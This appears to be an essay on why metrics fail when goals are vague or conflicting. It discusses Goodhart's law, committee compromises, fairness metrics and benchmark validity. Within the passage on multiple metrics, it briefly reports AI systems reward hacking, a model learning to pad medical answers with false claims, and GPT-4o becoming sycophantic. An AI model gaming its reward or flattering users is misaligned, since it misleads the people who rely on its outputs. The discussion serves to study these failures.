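Someone who expects AI to transform research soon can point to OpenAI's rising success rate, and a sceptic can point to Google DeepMind's steady index. Each can accept the other's figures, because agents may be improving quickly at tasks that are not yet the main constraint on progress.

Sceptics should become less sceptical if models started to improve faster for a given amount of computing power, especially if the companies' other spending and staffing had not changed much. They should also become less sceptical if agents began to succeed at work people now keep for themselves, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. There is little sign of this so far. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early evidence from a new Epoch AI test points to "No". METR (2026) also thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully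 automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this, even though the model was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable results. Neither finding rules out a large speed-up short of full automation.

Someone who expects rapid acceleration should have doubts if agents' success rates keep rising for another year or two while progress per unit of computing power stays on its old trend. They should also take it seriously if checking agents' work takes up most of the time people save by using them. Further increases in the amount of code or in spending on agents should not change either side's view much.

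The most persuasive evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company. The company could give some teams its newest agents and others an older model, provide them all with the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved a model over several months. This would be a larger version of METR's pilot, measuring research progress instead of the running time of one script. Such an experiment is also becoming more urgent, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But a company that thinks its newest agents are valuable will be reluctant to withhold them from half of its researchers, for much the same reason that METR's developers didn't want to work without AI.

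## Whether there is one goal for a metric to reflect

Someone who wants AI research to produce more capable models and someone who wants it to produce safer ones would count different things as progress, so even a perfect experiment on research speed would not settle an argument between them. Manheim points out that Goodhart's law doesn't cover this problem. Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell, a social scientist who described how people exploit the metrics used to judge them, both assumed that the goal was coherent and understood. Sometimes it is neither. No metric can capture an incoherent goal, which consists of aims that conflict or that nobody has defined.

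### Committees and schools

Manheim's simplest case is the committee whose members want incompatible things. How badly a shared metric must fail them depends on how much they disagree. Suppose two members each rate the same set of AI systems on the same scale, and their ratings have a correlation of r. The metric that does best by both is the average of their ratings, and its correlation with each member's ratings is

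√((1 + r)/2)

If r is −0.5, this comes to 0.5, and if r is −0.9, it comes to 0.22. Two people can therefore share some metric, though perhaps a very weak one, unless they are exactly opposed. Three people may be unable to share one even when they disagree much less. If the correlation between each pair's ratings is −0.5, the three people's ratings add up to the same total for every system, so a metric that correlates positively with one person's ratings must correlate negatively with another's.

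Education is a messier example. People want schools to make pupils curious, employable, well informed as citizens and satisfied with their lives. Manheim observes that these aims often conflict, that the people who set priorities seldom discuss them, and that the results take too long to appear. Schools fall back on grades and completion rates, which track long-term outcomes poorly. More measurement would help with part of this. A study that followed pupils for thirty years could show which schools produce satisfied adults, but a ministry would still have to decide how much employability to give up for curiosity.

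Manheim makes a similar complaint about the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Its inventor offered it as a measure of scientific output, a goal Manheim calls "woefully underspecified." A researcher with one paper cited 5,000 times has an h-index of 1, while a researcher with ten papers cited ten times each has an h-index of 10. Which of them has produced more depends on what "output" means, just as which of two language models is more capable depends on what "capability" means.

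A vague goal can be harmless or even useful, and most organisations have them. Manheim's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016) compares having one to writing a novel whose story becomes clear only as the novelist writes it. Conflicting goals are a different problem, because two people can become perfectly clear about what they want and still want opposite things.

### When a compromise is worse than no metric

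Suppose a school committee is choosing an AI tutor. A teacher wants pupils to work things out for themselves, and a parent wants homework to take up less of the evening. They compromise by adding together two scores from 0 to 10, one for how many questions the tutor asks pupils and one for how much homework gets finished on time.

| Tutor | Questions | Homework | Compromise score | Teacher's own rating | Parent's own rating |
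|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hints | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Gives answers | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Asks trivial questions, then gives answers | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1 | 6 |

The tutor that asks trivial questions wins easily, but both members would prefer the one that just gives answers, because it is quicker and does not create a false impression of teaching.

The conflict alone did not cause this. If the committee had added up the members' own ratings, the scores would have been 12, 11 and 7. When both members prefer one option to another, the preferred option gets a higher total, so the other can't come first. This kind of compromise produces an option nobody wants only when the measures are also faulty, as they usually are.

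Manheim claims that when people's goals are incompatible, a metric that ignores the conflict is "often worse than doing nothing at all", but gives no data on how often. Neth makes the claim more precise by defining two kinds of loss from maximising a proxy. The actual proxy loss is how much worse the resulting outcome is than the present situation, and the ideal proxy loss is how much worse it is than the best possible outcome. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone causes an actual loss of 1.75 for people who start with 3 of each. For people who start with 2 of each, the actual loss is −0.25, so they gain, although their ideal loss is 2.39.

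These sums need a single measure of value, which a divided committee doesn't have. But Neth's condition for harm requires only a ranking of outcomes, and that ranking can leave some pairs unranked. A committee can therefore say that a metric has made things worse if every member preferred the way things were. If the members are split, there may be no answer for the committee as a whole.

The evidence from training is mixed, since rubrics made one model's medical advice less appropriate than it had been before training but improved its writing. "Doing nothing" is also an unclear standard, because a school without a metric still has to pick a tutor, and may pick the one its most forceful committee member likes. Manheim's claim seems right about some cases, but "often" needs more support.

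Manheim is less opposed to combined metrics than this claim suggests. Using several measures limits the influence of any one and gives each faction something it wants. But the combination may be incoherent, and people find complicated or incoherent targets less motivating.

Sometimes averaging causes the confusion, and separate metrics clear it up. Manheim cites Leibowitz and Kelley, who showed that comparing groups of pupils separately can reverse education rankings. Suppose Region A has 200 rich pupils, of whom 90% pass an exam, and 800 poor pupils, of whom 60% pass. Region B has 800 rich pupils, of whom 85% pass, and 200 poor pupils, of whom 50% pass. Region B has the higher overall pass rate, 78% to 66%, but Region A does better with both groups. People who disagreed about which region taught its pupils better could settle the matter by looking at the separate figures.

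### Incoherent or only too complex to state

A goal that looks incoherent might just be very complicated. In an online forum discussion of Goodhart's law, one participant suggested that human goals could have millions or billions of terms, most of them hidden from introspection. On this view, nobody can tell a chaotically complex goal from an incoherent one by watching behaviour, because no two decisions are identical and any decision is the best one for some goal. Another participant replied that individuals are probably incoherent, that groups certainly are, and that fitting a complex but coherent model to an incoherent system predicts nothing.

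A user might prefer model A to B on Monday, B to C on Tuesday and C to A on Wednesday. We can always make these choices consistent by assuming that C is worth more to the user on Wednesdays. The drawback of adding such assumptions is easier to see with ten models, which make 45 pairs. A theory that gives each model one score uses only ten numbers and rules out cycles, so the user's choices can refute it. A theory with a separate term for every pair fits any 45 choices, but it doesn't predict how the user would compare those models with an eleventh.

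The reply is therefore right about theories that can explain anything. But failing to predict someone's choices doesn't prove them incoherent, because a complex goal would also be hard to infer from a few dozen choices. The claim that all groups are incoherent also goes too far, since many real sets of rankings combine without trouble despite Arrow's theorem.

A third participant remarked that people judge values by more than behaviour, which suggests a practical way forward. The evaluator can show the user all three choices and ask about them:

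- If the user withdraws one as a slip, collecting more choices will help, because slips tend to average out.
- If the user explains that Wednesday's task was different, the evaluator should add a metric for that kind of task.
- If the user stands by all three and can't say why, neither more data nor more metrics will produce a ranking. The user will have to decide what matters, or manage without a ranking.

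Coherence is also a low standard. Neth points out that an AI system could obey all the axioms of decision theory, including transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and kill everyone. Ranking language models by the length of their answers is also coherent.

### The case for keeping metrics that conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, think evaluators should keep inconsistent metrics instead of trying to remove the inconsistency. One reason they give is that different groups understand fairness differently, so an evaluator who drops a metric leaves the people whose view it reflects unrepresented. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity, while those from collectivist cultures emphasised equality and need more. They also doubt that a concept like fairness has a single defining property,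 any more than "game" does in Wittgenstein's example, so they think each metric can capture only part of it.

People's differing values are a good reason to report several metrics. Reporting several helps less when a court or hospital has to adopt one system, because the disagreement between the metrics is what made the choice difficult. Some differences between metrics also have nothing to do with values. For example, four slightly different methods of matching a model's answer to the answer key don't reflect four different moral outlooks.

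For decisions, Dai and Xiao recommend tolerating small violations of each metric. They cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found plenty of models that came close to satisfying fairness metrics that no model can satisfy exactly. The following invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 125 of 200 | 108 of 160 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 75 of 200 | 78 of 240 |
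| False negative rate | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 62.5% | 58.1% |

The base rates are 50% and 40%, so the tool can't equalise all three metrics, but none of the gaps is more than five percentage points. That settles the dispute for people who accept gaps of five points, but not for anyone who would allow only two, who can add that both error rates are worse for Group 1.

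Dai and Xiao also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet", which would record what each metric measures, its limits, and whose values it reflects or omits. The sheet would take little effort to fill in, and it would make it harder for evaluators to present a moral choice as a technical one.

Their other main argument is that conflicting targets are hard to game, because a system can't exploit the weaknesses of one metric without scoring worse on another. Part of their evidence is PCGrad, a method for training a model on several tasks at once, which improved both image labelling and depth estimation. But when a change that helps one task would harm another, PCGrad removes the conflicting part, so its success hardly shows that conflict is useful.

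A study of medical imaging supports them better. Adding a privacy requirement, which limited how much the model could memorise, lowered its AUC by 2% on the original test data but raised it by 5% at an outside hospital. This shows that a second objective can prevent overfitting to the training data. Exploiting a faulty metric is a different problem, though, because the fault remains however much data is used to train the model.

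Cases in which developers optimised a system against several metrics support a narrower claim, that using more metrics can help but does not reliably stop a system from exploiting them. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. A model trained on rubrics with many criteria still learned to write long medical answers with more false claims. A translation system that led on an average of five metrics did much worse with human judges. OpenAI believes that adding a reward signal helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

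Conflict between metrics helps when it counters a particular way of gaming one of them. A brevity metric would have conflicted with the medical rubrics, which mostly rewarded completeness, and would probably have kept the answers shorter. But it would not have penalized short, false answers. To prevent those, the developers would need an accuracy metric, whether or not it conflicted with the others.

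Dai and Xiao concede that metrics can be diverse without being inconsistent, but they expect diverse metrics to conflict almost inevitably in practice. They may be right, but the distinction still matters to a developer deciding which metric to add, because two metrics can conflict and still both miss the same fault.

### Defining the concept first

Researchers who study measurement would start with what someone wants to measure, before anyone has chosen a metric. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, the idea someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into numbers. The distinction matters even for height. A builder who sets a kitchen counter by the owner's standing height will get it wrong if the owner uses a wheelchair, even if the measurement is accurate.

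Some disputes are only about the procedure. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so would get less in benefits. Once everyone agrees that monthly income means one month's wages, they can settle the dispute by checking the payslips.

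Other disputes are about the concept being measured. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested" and see the COMPAS dispute as an argument about values, expressed in mathematical terms that make it harder for defendants and other affected people to take part.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same approach to generative AI. They want evaluators to narrow the broad set of things people mean by a term to an explicit definition before building a test. Machine learning researchers often skip the definition. For example, the designers of the mathematics benchmark MATH were interested in problem-solving, while those of FrontierMath were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. If one model leads on MATH and another on FrontierMath, both results can be right.

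Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but only about 41% had a widely accepted one. Just over half came with evidence that they measured what their designers intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the concept and measure its parts separately. If there is no consensus on a definition, designers can at least say what doesn't count, such as that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

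In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks that share a label agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated with each other. Benchmarks for a capability such as reasoning often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities as with each other.

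When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, the ranking was closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. The finding gives people a reason not to rely on that number alone, even if they disagree about what bias is.

The weak correlations between safety benchmarks are harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that low correlations could mean that one benchmark is faulty or that two benchmarks reflect different but reasonable ideas of safety. Strong correlations can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that risk scores based on arrests would tend to agree with each other while sharing the same flaw.

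Defining the concept can end a dispute if people have been using one word for two things and can each have their own metric. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of software engineers who want to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in an application, and cognitive scientists who want to compare the model with human thinking. The two groups can settle their dispute by using different tests.

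If everyone has to accept one answer, defining a term may only move the dispute to the definition. Wallach and colleagues ask how long a passage must be before a model counts as having regurgitated its training data, for example 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50. If a publisher sues a developer over a 40-token passage, the publisher will argue for 30 and the developer for 50, because each can see which threshold would help it win.

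Moving the argument from metrics to goals still helps somewhat, because a novelist can have an opinion about how much copying is too much without understanding how the test works. But somebody has to make the final choice, and Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks have become a tool of power for well-resourced institutions.

### Remedies for an unclear goal

Manheim recommends structured discussion, in which the people involved look for a compromise on the goal as well as the metric. The teacher and the parent might agree on a tutor that gives hints in mathematics and answers in other subjects, an option they would not have found from either of their measures. Manheim warns that no compromise can achieve conflicting goals, and that these discussions are too expensive for most small problems. Neth's reasoning implies that finding and pursuing the real goal is worthwhile if it costs less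 than the ideal proxy loss. A school can't calculate that loss, but it can judge that choosing a tutor for every pupil deserves more discussion than choosing a typeface.

People can also set an acceptable level for each measure instead of maximising a score, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This works well for conflicting aims because nobody has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. The committee could require that homework take less than an hour and that most pupils can solve a similar problem alone the next day. Once a tutor met both requirements, its developer would also have less reason to exploit the measures.

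Thresholds can also cause problems. Manheim describes a limit on airline crews' working hours that airlines began to treat as a target, and crews may now be more overworked than before. Countries that had met some emissions targets had no reason to do more. If no tutor passes both of the committee's tests, or if several do, the members still have to choose. Manheim suggests that people who can't agree on a metric could pick one at random, though participants may consider this unfair.

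Human judgement is most useful when people can recognise what they want but can't define it. Programmers who rate each other's work can mark down sloppy code written quickly, which a count of lines would reward. But rating takes time, and people can raise their ratings by flattering colleagues or looking busy. Ratings also don't resolve differences in aims, since the teacher and the parent would each rate the tutors by their own aims.

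When a metric would do more harm than good, Manheim suggests abandoning it or keeping it without attaching rewards. He cites research by Rasul and colleagues in which civil servants did better with autonomy, which is hard to combine with extensive measurement. A company could also use its performance figures to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling, instead of using them to set bonuses.

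AI developers can't give up metrics, because training needs some signal of what counts as better. They can keep a particular metric out of training and use it only to look for faults, but this takes discipline. England's phonics check began as a way to find young children at risk of struggling to read, but officials soon began using it to grade their teachers and schools.
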